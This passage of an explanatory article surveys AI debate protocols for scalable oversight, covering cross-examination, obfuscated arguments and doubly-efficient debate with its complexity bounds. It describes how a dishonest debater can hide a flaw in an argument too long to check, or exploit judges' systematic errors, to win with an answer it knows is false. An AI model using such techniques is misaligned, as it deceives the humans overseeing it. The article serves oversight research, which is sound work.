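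Commenters on the write-up soon found two problems with this. Carol is right half the time just by guessing, so a dishonest team should call a challenge as soon as its chance of convincing the judge falls below 50 per cent, even if a wrong guess loses the debate. One commenter thought this was fatal, because a baseless challenge should have almost no chance of winning. The challenge also leaks information, because Carol reads everything that has happened. A team caught between two conflicting positions could therefore call a challenge just to coordinate.

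One commenter suggested removing Carol and letting Alice win if Bob and Dan gave different answers to her yes-or-no question. But then Alice could ask something so obscure that two honest people might well disagree, and Bob and Dan could protect themselves by always saying yes. Commenters replied that the rules could randomly reverse the wording for one of the two, or that Alice could word her question so that a yes helped her. Carol is also useful because she can recognise that "dog" and "canine" are the same answer.

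### From PSPACE to NEXP

The halving method needs states short enough to write down, so Barnes and colleagues consider a computation with exponentially many steps whose states are too long for the judge to read. Alice can describe each state only loosely, and exponentially many exact states may fit her description of the midpoint. Some of these follow from the state before and others lead to the state after, but none does both. Bob can ask for individual bits, but a polynomial number of questions won't tell him which half is wrong. This is the same trick as in the example with the number 5, except that there are now far too many readings to rule out one by one.

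If Bob can question copies of Alice as she was at the start of the debate, she is committed to one exact history of the computation. If her copies usually give the same value for each bit of every state, Bob knows these values and can repeatedly halve the computation until one wrong step remains. That step involves only a few bits. If Alice changes a bit to make the step look right, Bob asks the copies for that bit and shows the judge the contradiction.

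The earlier example of a short program that describes an enormous map gives a shorter proof of the theorem. Suppose the map has 2<sup>100</sup> countries and Alice claims that three colours are enough for it. The full colouring wouldn't fit in all the computer storage on Earth.

1. The judge saves copies of Alice.
2. Bob names two countries and claims that they border each other and that Alice gives them the same colour.
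3. The judge runs the program to check that they share a border.
4. The judge asks one copy of Alice for the colour of one country, and a separate copy for the colour of the other.
5. Alice wins if the two colours differ and both are among the three allowed.

If a valid colouring exists, Alice answers from it and wins whichever border Bob names. If none exists, her answers to all possible questions still define a colouring, but it must have a fault at some border, and Bob names that border. Alice's copies replace a proof with 2<sup>100</sup> entries, of which the judge reads only two. Any problem in NEXP translates into a colouring problem of this kind, so the same debate settles all of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reuse the pattern in their 2026 paper, where one debater simulates the judge's computation, the other points to an alleged error, and the judge checks that one spot.

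A map of four countries that all border one another, which can't be coloured with only three colours, shows why the copies must be separate. If a single Alice heard both countries Bob named, she could always give them different colours, and he would never catch her. If separate copies each hear only one country, and a given country always gets the same colour, at least two of the four must share a colour.

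This argument shows that debate with cross-examination can answer every question in NEXP, but it may be able to answer harder ones too. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) compares supervision proposals by the classes they "access". A proposal accesses a class if, for every problem in it, a polynomial-time person has a strategy under which any optimal model gives the right answer. Hubinger notes that his proofs give only lower bounds. Six days later, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (HCH is an idealised person who can consult copies of themselves), he raised the lower bounds for three proposals from PSPACE to EXP and again listed debate with cross-examination under NEXP.

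The class of problems that debate with cross-examination can settle is unlikely to equal NEXP. The debate about the map also settles whether no valid colouring exists, with Bob defending a colouring and Alice looking for a fault. In general, debate with cross-examination settles every problem whose "no" answers have proofs checkable in exponential time. Complexity theorists don't expect all of those problems to be in NEXP.

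### Provers who can't communicate

Complexity theory already had a similar result. In a *multi-prover interactive proof*, a verifier questions two or more provers who can't hear one another. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved in 1991 that such proofs can establish exactly the claims in NEXP, a theorem known as MIP = NEXP. Here the equality does hold, because all the provers want the verifier to say yes.

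The provers are all on the same side, so none of them points out the fault, and if an enormous map has only one bad border, a verifier who checks borders at random will almost never find it. The proof of MIP = NEXP solves this problem with algebra, as Shamir's proof does. Cross-examination relies on Bob to point out the fault, so it still works when the final check is a question to a person, as the halving argument does.

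The advantage of cross-examination depends heavily on isolating the provers. Gutoski (2010) studied games between two teams of two provers who use *no-signalling* strategies, in which partners' answers can depend on each other as long as neither answer reveals anything about the question the other partner received. On the four-country map, for example, each prover's colour could look random, but the two colours would always match if the verifier asked both about the same country and always differ otherwise. These provers would pass every test, even though three colours can't cover the map. Real provers can't do this without communicating. Gutoski proved that if they could, games with one question to each prover and one answer back could decide only problems in PSPACE, so this small amount of coordination would cancel the advantage.

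### Whether real copies would behave this way

The colouring argument needs the copies to answer as one fixed function. Dishonest copies that answer at random are exposed by their contradictions, but an honest model also occasionally makes mistakes. If each of its answers has a 5 per cent chance of contradicting the others, there is about a 40 per cent chance of at least one contradiction in ten attempts, and the rules let the examiner show the judge only that one. Showing the judge all ten answers would reduce this problem.

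Bob must also know what Alice's copies would say. Suppose she secretly picks one of the faulty colourings of the four-country map before the judge saves her copies, and each of the six borders is equally likely to be the bad one. With only one guess, Bob catches her one time in six. Barnes and colleagues assume that he knows her choice because the two debaters are copies of each other. A commenter objected that two copies working on separate puzzles would learn little about each other's. Someone replied, with a fair amount of uncertainty, that the debaters could share activations, the values a model computes as it runs, as well as weights.

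This shared knowledge creates a problem for training. A dishonest debater wants its copies to agree with one another in ways that its opponent, also a copy, can't predict. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are identical and teammates lose if they play different moves. If teammates can work out that they should both play rock, their opponents can work it out too and play paper. If teammates choose at random, they often fail to match. Barnes and colleagues think a game with cross-examination has no equilibrium, but the hope behind debate was that self-play would bring the debaters close to one.

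Questions in ordinary language may also reveal too much. In the colouring debate, each copy of Alice hears only the number of one country. But a copy asked whether "the iceberg" includes the air can guess that the term has become important, and a carelessly phrased question may even show which step is under attack, so the examiner has a reason to phrase questions neutrally.

Questioning a copy takes little computation, but giving consistent answers may take a lot. Each copy of an honest Alice has to work out its entry in the same enormous colouring without seeing what the other copies say, and Bob has to find the one bad border in a false colouring, so this theorem too assumes unlimited computing power. In the same write-up, Barnes and colleagues worried about arguments too long for either debater to check, and by the end of 2020 they considered this a more serious problem than ambiguity.

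## Why does the guarantee fail when the debaters have limited computing power?

By Theorem 1, the debater on the right side of a question always has a winning reply, but a real debater may be unable to find it. Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater can exploit this using an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know its conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong. But the argument has too many steps to search, and neither debater knows which step is wrong, not even the one who wrote it.

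### Pipes, trains and icebergs

Barnes and colleagues describe how Barnes ran into the problem in 2019 while playing both sides of a debate about two pipes that squirt water. She believed that without friction both pipes must squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used the Bernoulli principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that the pressure was higher in one pipe and so its water would go further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't point to the mistake. The perpetual motion argument might have convinced a judge, but the team didn't want to rely on it because the judge would then have been weighing two whole arguments instead of checking one small claim.

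By December 2020, after many debates, Barnes and Christiano thought a dishonest debater could make an argument whose flaw the honest debater couldn't find, on every physics question they were studying. The judges were paid online workers who had answered five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they were careful readers but not physicists. The published examples concern an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each is a tree of subquestions with dishonest answers, and the only apparent way to find the flaw is to check every answer.

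The honest arguments were also long. Barnes and Christiano drew parts of two honest trees, and each already had about 30 entries when less than half complete. At the ends of the branches, the largest disagreement was between probabilities of about 100 and 96 per cent. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99 per cent sure to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

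This is good evidence that skilled people can write obfuscated arguments, but it doesn't show how often they would fool anyone. Barnes told Filan that the team "came up with a bunch of these arguments, eyeballed them" and had not firmly established the result or systematically shown the arguments to other experts. She could sometimes see that an argument in mechanics looked suspicious, because arguments from energy are usually simpler, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

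Barnes and Christiano also give a general method for defending a false claim *F*. Alice picks a statement *A* that neither debater can check and that has an even chance of being true. She then claims that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. If *A* is true, her second claim is false because *F* is false, and if *A* is false, so is her first claim. Bob knows that exactly one of her claims is false, but he can't tell which.

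When Bob challenges *A*, Alice picks another uncheckable statement, *B*. She claims that *B* implies *A*, and that if *B* implies *A*, then *A* is true. If *A* is false, exactly one of these claims is false, and which one depends on whether *B* is true. She can defend the claim that *A* implies *F* in the same way. After two rounds there are four possible claims, and each has a one in four chance of being the false one. After 20 rounds there are more than a million, and Alice only has to write out the ones Bob asks about.

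### Factoring a large number

For example, RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Finding those primes is far beyond ordinary computing power, but showing that the number isn't prime is easy. For any odd prime *p*, dividing 2<sup>*p*−1</sup> by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2<sup>90</sup> by 91 leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test is a more reliable version of this method, and a computer can run it on RSA-2048 in moments.

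Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. Bob runs a primality test and knows she is wrong. Alice then divides the possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. She only has to go up to the square root, which has 309 digits, because any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than that. Exactly one of her ten claims is false, but Bob would have to factor RSA-2048 to pick the right interval every time. He picks an interval, Alice splits it into ten again, and they continue until one number is left. The judge divides RSA-2048 by that number, almost certainly finds a remainder, and gives Alice the win, even though she doesn't know the factors either.

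Cross-examination doesn't help Bob here, because Alice has no reason to change her answer. Her copies will all say that no interval contains a factor.

Bob could offer a proof that the primality test is reliable. Alice can answer that the proof must contain a mistake, though she doesn't know where. Bob says the same about her intervals. In both cases the judge sees a long argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't. Any step the judge checks in Bob's argument will be correct, and so will almost any step in Alice's.

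Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate. The proof is fairly short, and Bob could probably convince the judge that finding a mistake in it is much easier than factoring the number. If Alice still can't find a mistake, that is evidence that there isn't one. Barnes and Christiano were more worried about subjects like physics, where the honest argument can be as long and complicated as the dishonest one.

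### The odds of finding the flaw by chance

If Alice splits each claim into *q* subclaims and the debate has *d* levels, there are *q*<sup>*d*</sup> possible endpoints. If Bob guesses at random at each level, his chance of reaching a single flaw is 1/*q*<sup>*d*</sup>. In the earlier debate about primes below 16, *q* was 2 and *d* was 4, so his chance was one in sixteen. With ten subclaims and six levels, it is one in a million, and Bob would need about 690,000 debates to have an even chance of catching Alice once. For RSA-2048, Bob is in effect guessing a 309-digit number one digit at a time.

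Adding more flaws helps Bob only in proportion to their number. Barnes and colleagues give an example in which Alice spreads a lie over many intervals. Suppose both debaters happen to know how many numbers of some kind a long interval contains. They can count exactly in short intervals, but can only roughly estimate the count in intervals of intermediate length. Alice adds 8 to the true total. She estimates the count for each half, then raises both estimates equally until they add up to her total. On average, each half is now 4 too high. She splits the halves in the same way, so each quarter is on average 2 too high, and so on. Bob's estimates are too rough to show which half is worse. If the interval contains 1,024 short ones, only about eight of Alice's final counts will be wrong, and Bob has less than a 1 per cent chance of reaching one of them by guessing.

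Training runs many debates, so a debater who is caught lying one time in a thousand may still be caught often enough to learn from it, but one who is caught one time in 10<sup>309</sup> would in practice never be caught. Barnes and Christiano therefore concluded that debate might still verify arguments too large for an unaided person to check, but that those arguments may have to be small compared with the computation spent on training.

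### What the honest debater knows

Limited computing power doesn't always break the guarantee. That depends on what the honest debater knows.

Suppose Alice claims that a 617-digit number ending in 5 is prime. Bob knows that 5 is a factor, so he wins by picking the interval containing 5 every time. He could never search the whole tree, but the proof of Theorem 1 only uses his ability to make the right choice at each turn, so it still applies here.

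If Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime, Bob knows she is wrong but not where her argument fails. The theorem remains true because a winning sequence of choices still exists, but it assumes optimal play, and Bob can't find that sequence. A commenter on the post noticed the same problem in the debate about the ball. The honest debater had spread his doubts evenly over the steps, as someone would if he knew only that the conclusion was false.

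Now suppose Alice claims that the smaller prime factor of RSA-2048 ends in 3. It must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and neither debater knows which. This also violates the earlier premise that at least one debater can tell which answer is right. Neither debater can deliberately defend the truth, so luck or style decides who wins.

For safety, the RSA-2048 debate is the most troubling of the three. When a system recommends a plan, Barnes and Christiano want it to tell people about any harm it expects the plan to do. If the system doesn't know about the harm, it fails for lack of competence, which debate was never meant to fix. In an obfuscated argument, the system knows its answer is wrong, and the judge's verdict still rewards it for giving that answer.

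Irving and colleagues already knew in 2018 that debaters could be unable to play optimally. Barnes and Christiano later observed that people debating in ordinary language can create this situation deliberately. They think it arises because experts often know things through experience and concepts that a layperson lacks. A physicist may be right to feel 90 per cent sure of an answer but unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. When an opponent builds an argument out of simpler steps, the physicist may sense that the conclusion is wrong but not know which step is wrong.

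### Attempted repairs

The 2020 rules, like the scheme in the 2018 paper, were designed to reward debaters for admitting uncertainty. Debaters state probabilities, and a scoring rule penalises overconfidence. If the honest probability of a claim is 98 per cent and an opponent says 99.99 per cent, the opponent scores slightly better than an honest debater 98 times out of 100 and much worse the other two, so the honest debater scores better on average.

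In an obfuscated argument of a million steps, though, Bob can say only that each step has a one in a million chance of being wrong. Alice can claim one in ten million, which would make her whole argument about 90 per cent reliable. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, Bob's average advantage is then about 1.4 millionths of a point per debate, so a tiny error by the judge would outweigh it. The judge also can't simply side with whoever admits uncertainty, because a dishonest debater can claim that any sound argument has a flaw somewhere.

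Another response is to trust only robust arguments, which stay correct unless many steps are wrong. If an argument with 10,000 steps fails only when at least 1,000 of them are wrong, checking 44 random steps will expose a failed argument at least 99 per cent of the time. If one wrong step is enough to make the argument fail, the same number of checks will find that step less than 1 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments this robust, or by arguments small enough to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later made robustness a formal condition for prover-estimator debate.

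Sharing activations between the two debaters would expose a flaw that Alice had planted and remembered, but it doesn't help Bob if Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either.

A commenter suggested that Bob could start a separate debate about whether Alice's argument was built to hide a flaw. The reply was that Bob's reasons may be hard to defend in a debate. A physicist might say that breaking a problem down in a certain way tends to make it messy, but have only the experience of solving many problems to support this. Barnes and Christiano hoped that another method, *imitative generalisation*, could capture this kind of knowledge. It searches for written rules that people find plausible and that help them label the training data correctly. Barnes told Filan that they had no version of it that seemed likely to work.

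One proposed fix is to make both debaters write out their whole arguments at the start, so that each can search the other's and quote from it. This works only for arguments short enough to write down. If the debaters run in polynomial time, debate can settle only problems in MA instead of PSPACE. MA is roughly NP with a judge who may flip coins. Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 protocol, also has a debater write out its whole argument.

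*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 follow-up to that protocol, shows how much extra work this requires. Suppose an AI system can answer a question in 1,000 steps, and explaining each step to a person takes another 1,000. The full explanation has a million steps. If Bob could point to the one bad step, Alice would only have to write about 2,000 steps. But if neither debater can tell whether the individual steps are right, Alice can get just one wrong, and Bob has to ask her to explain all 1,000.

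The same post proposes a test for bluffing. Bob secretly picks two primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in some interval. Because Bob knows the answer, he can expose the copy if it falsely claims to know it too. If the copy admits that it doesn't know, Alice's claims about RSA-2048 look doubtful.

This works only if Bob can invent problems that he can solve but that look just like the real ones. For some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, it is hard to produce even one puzzle together with its answer. A commenter asked why Alice couldn't say "I don't know" to the test question. The reply was that her answer would count against her only if the two problems were similar in difficulty, and that nobody on the team knew how to define that similarity usefully. The team had already found a different protocol that worked better.

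### The same problem in amplification

Amplification has no dishonest debater, but the same thing can happen when a person breaks a question down badly. Suppose the person wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime and asks the system whether each of the ten intervals contains a factor. The system can't tell, so it answers "no" each time because that is more likely to be right. Nine of its ten answers are correct. The person combines them, concludes that the number is prime, and trains the system on that answer.

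If the person had asked about the steps of a primality test instead, the system could have answered every question and the conclusion would have been right. The person can't always tell a bad breakdown from a good one without following every branch to the end, which for the intervals means checking about 10<sup>308</sup> numbers. Barnes and Christiano thought the problem might limit amplification as much as debate.

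## How can an honest debater win with ordinary computing power?

No protocol can guarantee that debaters with ordinary computing power will settle every question in PSPACE, so in 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues started from a narrower class: tasks that people could check step by step if they had enough time. In their model, doubly-efficient debate, the judge only has to check one step. They proved that an honest debater can win these debates with little more computation than the task itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

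### Three costs

A task in this model is a program *M*, which can be a set of instructions in plain language. Running it takes *T* steps. Some steps query the oracle, which here covers search results and sensor readings as well as human judgement. Alice argues that the program's answer is yes, and Bob argues that it is no. A debate protocol consists of an honest strategy for each of them and the judge's rules for deciding who won. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure its cost with three quantities:

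- *debater time*, the number of steps an honest strategy takes;
- *judge time*, the number of steps it takes to apply the rules;
- *queries*, the number of questions the judge puts to the oracle.

A debate protocol is *doubly efficient* if debater time is polynomial in the length of the question, judge time grows at most linearly with the lengths of the question and a single query, and the number of queries grows more slowly than the length of the question, or ideally stays constant. The name comes from earlier work on a client who pays an untrusted server to run a computation and wants to check the result with little computation. The honest strategies must satisfy completeness and soundness against every possible opponent, including those that exceed the limit on debater time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as a formal version of the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

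During training, people answer only the judge's queries. After training, the two systems still debate, but nobody answers queries. Users accept Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

The table shows the resources required in the paper's theorems. It leaves out constant factors, which matter a great deal. *S* is the amount of memory the program uses, *l* is the length of a query, and *K* measures how sensitive the program is to small errors.

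| Theorem | Setting | Debater time | Judge time | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | limited memory, fixed judgements | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | constant |
| 5.3 | full transcript, fixed judgements | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | constant |
| 6.2 | full transcript, random judgements | *K*²*T* log *T* | *K*² + *l* log *T* | *K*² |
| 7.1 | as 5.3, with a proposed solution | *T* | *l* log *T* | constant |
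| 7.2 | as 6.2, with a proposed solution | *K*²*T* log *T* | *K*² + *l* log *T* | *K*² |

### Halving again

Theorem 5.1 uses the halving protocol from the 2018 model. The judge checks the last disputed step with at most one query.

The honest players can now do their part with ordinary computing power. An honest Alice runs the program once. An honest Bob checks both halves in each round, which takes *T* steps in the first round, *T*/2 in the next, and so on, for a total of less than 2*T*. For a program of 1,048,576 steps, that is about two million steps, whereas an honest Bob needed about 10<sup>50</sup> in the debate about primes below 10<sup>100</sup>.

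The judge still has to read a full state of the program in every round. If the program keeps 50 pages of working notes, the judge reads 1,000 pages over 20 rounds. This still compares well with the best known single-prover method, which can't handle an oracle and whose verifier's time grows with the square of the program's memory.

### Writing everything down

Theorem 5.3 removes the dependence on memory.

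1. Alice writes out the full transcript of the program.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries that this step depends on.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks the step, using at most one query.

The earlier contract passes if people would approve all 300 clauses. Alice's transcript contains 300 predicted answers and a running result. If she writes "yes" for clause 212 and people would say no, Bob points to clause 212 and a person reads it. If she correctly writes "no" but leaves the running result at "all fine so far", Bob points to the running result, and the judge doesn't need to ask anyone. If Bob falsely objects to clause 40, a person reads it and confirms Alice's answer, so she wins. The honest debater wins in each case, and a person reads at most one clause.

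Obfuscated arguments don't work here because the program fixes how the task breaks down into steps. In the debate about RSA-2048, Alice could choose a breakdown whose flaw neither debater could find. Here, a wrong conclusion must come from at least one wrong step, and Bob finds it by running the program himself and comparing his transcript with Alice's.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues state the theorem for debates with cross-examination, which in their definition also lets the judge skip most of the debate. In this protocol the judge does skip most of the debate, but no one questions a copy of a debater.

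### When people disagree

Two people asked whether a study is badly flawed may give different answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model a judgement as the answer of a randomly chosen person, as researchers already do with ratings when they train language models on human feedback. A program that relies on these judgements can give different results each time it runs. The correct answer is yes if the program outputs yes more than two thirds of the time, and no if it outputs yes less than one third of the time. The theorem doesn't cover programs in between.

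This brings back the problem of the 1,000 coin tosses, where Alice could claim heads every time because no single toss looked suspicious. The protocol for Theorem 6.2 solves it by letting Alice state probabilities but not choose outcomes. The debaters go through the program step by step:

1. Alice states the probability that the next entry is "yes", given the entries it depends on.
2. Each debater asks a copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1.
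3. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. The entry is "yes" if the result is no larger than Alice's probability, and "no" otherwise.
4. Bob can accept this and go on to the next step, or he can stop the debate.
5. If Bob stops, the judge asks people the disputed question many times and compares the share of "yes" answers with Alice's probability. Alice wins if the two are close enough, and Bob wins if they aren't.
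6. If Bob never stops, the last entry in the transcript decides the debate.

For example, if the copies give 0.62 and 0.71, the sum is 1.33 and the result is 0.33. This is below the stated probability of 0.5, so the entry is "yes". The result is evenly spread between 0 and 1 as long as one of the numbers is random and independent of the other, so an honest debater's copy is enough to keep the draw fair. The rule uses copies because a debater who heard the other number before choosing its own could pick the outcome. In the coin example, Alice can get 1,000 heads only by claiming that heads is far more likely than it is, and Bob can then stop the debate.

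The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher's instructions are to search for studies, keep those that meet certain criteria, analyse them with a standard statistical model and measure how much they differ. One criterion excludes studies with clear methodological flaws, and another keeps only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks.

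Alice follows the instructions and writes down whatever is relevant to each step, such as the passages that led her to include a study. Suppose she says there is a 75 per cent chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a study, and the draw excludes it. Bob can dispute the 75 per cent figure but not the exclusion itself, because a fair draw sometimes excludes a study that most people would keep. If he disputes the figure, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75 per cent.

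### Why the honest debater still wins

How close is close enough depends on a number *d*, which the protocol sets to 150*K*, rounded up. With *K* = 1:

| Rule | Threshold | For *K* = 1, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| An honest Alice's estimate is this close to the truth | 1/(8*d*) | 0.08 |
| The judge sides with Bob from this difference | 1/(4*d*) | 0.17 |
| An honest Bob stops the debate from this difference | 1/(2*d*) | 0.33 |

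The debaters and the judge all estimate probabilities from samples, so each is occasionally wrong. Bob's threshold is wider than the judge's, so he objects only when he is likely to win.

If Alice strays far from the truth, Bob almost certainly notices, and the judge almost certainly agrees with him. If she stays within his threshold, the debate continues as though people's answers had slightly different probabilities from the real ones. The proof treats the debate as a run of the same program with a slightly altered oracle, and bounds how much that alteration can change the final answer. The honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5. Taking the majority verdict of 101 debates raises this to about 98 per cent.

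### The Lipschitz condition

Small errors can add up. Suppose a program makes 1,000 queries and outputs yes only if every answer is yes. If each answer is yes with probability 99.85 per cent, the program outputs yes about 22 per cent of the time, so the correct verdict is no. Alice states 99.97 per cent at every step. Each statement is off by only 0.12 percentage points, which is within the judge's tolerance when *K* = 1. But with her figures the program outputs yes about 74 per cent of the time, which reverses the verdict.

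In general, an error of about 1/*T* at each of *T* steps can add up to an error of about 1 in the final probability. The theorem therefore needs a condition on the program. *M* is *K-Lipschitz* at the oracle *O* if, for every other oracle *O*′,

max<sub>*x*</sub> |P[*M*<sup>*O*</sup>(*x*) = 1] − P[*M*<sup>*O*′</sup>(*x*) = 1]| < *K* · max<sub>*z*</sub> |P[*O*(*z*) = 1] − P[*O*′(*z*) = 1]|

Here *x* is any question the program can receive, and *z* is any query it can make. If the probability of each answer changes by at most 1 percentage point, the probability that the program says yes changes by less than *K* points.

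Every program satisfies the condition if *K* is roughly as large as *T*, and the program that needs 1,000 yeses is close to that worst case. The judge's queries grow with *K*², so the protocol saves work only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of *T*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues focus mainly on programs whose *K* stays constant as *T* grows.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues added an example in the version they published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. Suppose someone asks a large group a yes-or-no question. Errors in a few answers hardly affect the share who say yes, but they can change whether the number of yeses is odd or even. With 1,000 answers and a one in a thousand chance of error in each, the odd-or-even result is right only about 57 per cent of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that asking for such a fragile result is hardly meaningful,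 even with real answers from people.

That defence is convincing for odd and even, but less so for contracts, the paper's own opening example. The paper mentions misplaced commas that caused losses of millions of dollars to show why every passage has to be right. A program that rejects a contract if a single clause fails is sensitive to small errors. If nearly everyone would approve each of the 300 clauses, *K* is about 300.

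The client can fix this by changing the program. Suppose it asks 101 people about each clause and goes with the majority. If at least 90 per cent of people would approve each clause, a small change in that share almost never changes the majority, and *K* falls below 4. This doesn't work when people are evenly split on a clause, because a small change in opinion can then reverse the vote. So the condition excludes tasks whose result depends on many close votes, and it's not obvious how many important tasks are like that.

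### How large the constant is

When judgements are fixed, "a constant number of queries" means at most one. When they are random, it means something very different. If Bob stops the debate, the judge takes

*r* = 192 · *d*² · log 100

samples of the disputed judgement. For *K* = 1, *d* is 150 and *d*² is 22,500. The logarithm is the natural one, because the proof chooses *r* to make 2*e*<sup>−*r*/(192*d*²)</sup> equal to 1/50. So *r* is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million. At one minute per answer, settling one disputed step would take one person about 166 years of full-time work. With *K* = 2 the judge needs about 80 million answers, and with *K* = 10 about two billion.

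These numbers don't depend on *T*, so a program with a trillion steps needs no more human answers than one with a thousand. But if a task needs fewer than 19.9 million judgements, having people carry out every step takes fewer human answers than judging the debate would. It is also more reliable, because a single run of the program is right at least two thirds of the time, while the theorem guarantees only three fifths for a debate. However, the judge needs human answers only when Bob stops the debate.

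The proof uses far more samples than it needs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound sharper than the one in the proof, cuts the 19.9 million samples to about 3.3 million. The proof also works with *d* = 30, which brings the number down to about 130,000 and leaves the honest debater with at least a 57 per cent chance of winning. That is still a year of one person's time for one disputed step, so the theorem is better read as a claim about how the required work grows than as a plan for running debates.

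The debaters' sampling takes more computation. An honest debater takes 192 · *d*² · log(100*T*) samples at every step. With *K* = 1 and a million steps, that is about 80 million predictions of human judgement per step, or 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> for the debate. A model that could state probabilities directly wouldn't need to sample, but its probabilities would have to be accurate to within a tenth of a percentage point.

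### The computer-checked proof

The conference version uses the same constants as the 2023 preprint. A third version of the theorem is written in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) called it "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step". The main purpose of the formalization was to learn Lean 4.

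In the Lean version, a shared random draw that neither debater controls replaces the numbers from the two copies. The constants also differ from the paper's, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues tell readers who are unsure to trust the ones in Lean. The figure of 19.9 million therefore applies to the protocol as printed in the paper. Irving explained that the Lean theorem's figures of 3/5 for completeness and soundness are both probabilities of success and only need to be above one half. The paper's soundness of 2/5 is the dishonest debater's chance of winning, so the two statements agree.

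According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the project's documentation, the computer-checked part covers correctness but not memory use, and it measures time only by counting oracle queries. Its slightly different Lipschitz condition makes the theorem slightly stronger. Given the definitions, the claim that the honest debater is more likely to win therefore has strong support, but the check doesn't test whether those definitions fit human judges.

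### Debating a proposed solution

So far, the researcher has supplied the program, but people will often want an AI system to come up with the plan itself. In the caffeine example, the researcher could ask whether caffeine improves learning and tell the system to write a plan, justify each step and carry it out. The plan and its justification are the proposed solution, which complexity theorists call a *witness*. The program *M* checks that each step of the justification is clearly correct and then carries out the plan.

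The protocol begins with one extra move, in which Alice states her solution *w*. The debate then continues as before about whether *M* accepts *w*. If no valid solution exists, Bob can refute whatever Alice proposes. Theorem 7.1 covers fixed judgements, for problems in NP with access to the oracle, and Theorem 7.2 covers random judgements, for problems in MA with the same access. Theorem 7.1 gives debater time as *T*, but its proof uses the running time from Theorem 5.3, which is *T* log *T*.

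Brown-Cohen and colleagues think these problems are arguably the most important for safety, because they include the case where an AI system proposes a plan and argues at length that the plan will have the desired effect.

The theorems assume that an honest Alice already has a valid solution *w*, and the time limit covers only defending it, not finding it. A win for Alice is evidence that her plan is good, but Bob can win even when a good plan exists if Alice can't find it.

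### The price of a full transcript

All the protocols with a full transcript require the debaters to produce the whole argument in steps that people could check one at a time, although people never have to read it all.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* discusses a possible defence of this requirement. According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, an ordinary computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and AI systems both perform computations, so anything a system can work out should have a version in human steps that is only polynomially longer. But that version can still be far too long, since squaring a million steps gives a trillion. A system might learn during training to solve a problem with a quick heuristic, when the reasoning in human steps would be as long as all the data it was trained on.

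The same post illustrates the difficulty with Robert Moses, who held no elected office but drafted laws for New York State and gave himself enormous power by placing a few key phrases in them. The legislators who passed the laws didn't notice. The post's answer is to train a system as skilled as Moses together with an equally skilled opponent.

The opponent can only win by pointing to a step that people would recognise as wrong. A reader who saw one of Moses's phrases on its own might well have approved it, so the program would need steps that check how clauses work together. A law with 300 clauses has 44,850 pairs of clauses and about 4.5 million groups of three. The judge still looks at only one of them, but both debaters have to go through them all. Whoever wrote the program also has to have thought of checking groups of three.

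Shorter transcripts would need steps that only the AI systems understand, with people checking an explanation of one disputed step. This makes obfuscated arguments possible again, as the earlier example of 1,000 steps with 1,000 steps of explanation showed.

### Open problems

Brown-Cohen and colleagues ended their paper with several open questions, and two of them concern its strongest assumptions.

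The model assumes that debaters can predict human judgement very accurately. Suppose honest Alice's predictions are usually off by about 1 percentage point, which would be impressive for questions such as whether a study has a clear flaw. With *K* = 1, the judge tolerates errors of only 0.17 points. In a review with 1,000 such judgements, dishonest Bob only has to find one of her errors, and the theorem allows him unlimited computing power to search for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether debate still works if the debaters have only an approximately correct oracle.

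The other assumption is that human judgement is right, apart from random variation. Theorem 6.2 allows people to disagree, but if most of them make the same mistake, the protocol treats the mistake as the truth. The theorem guarantees only that a debate reaches the verdict people would have reached by checking everything. A dishonest Alice who chooses her own solution can exploit this by looking for a plan whose only bad step is one that people tend to misjudge. In their conference slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed such systematic errors as future work. The paper suggests modelling them with an oracle that gives wrong answers either on a limited set of queries that an adversary chooses or on a random set.

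The conference version also asks whether fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, would describe human judgement better than random answers do. Another question is how a protocol could distinguish real randomness from a judge's lack of knowledge. If 60 per cent of raters see a flaw in a study, the study might be a borderline case, or the other 40 per cent might not know enough statistics to see the flaw, but the protocol treats both cases the same way.

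In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a protocol intended to let an honest debater win efficiently even when no transcript is short enough for people to check. Debaters with ordinary computing power can argue about such a task without writing everything out only if something stops a dishonest debater from hiding a flaw.

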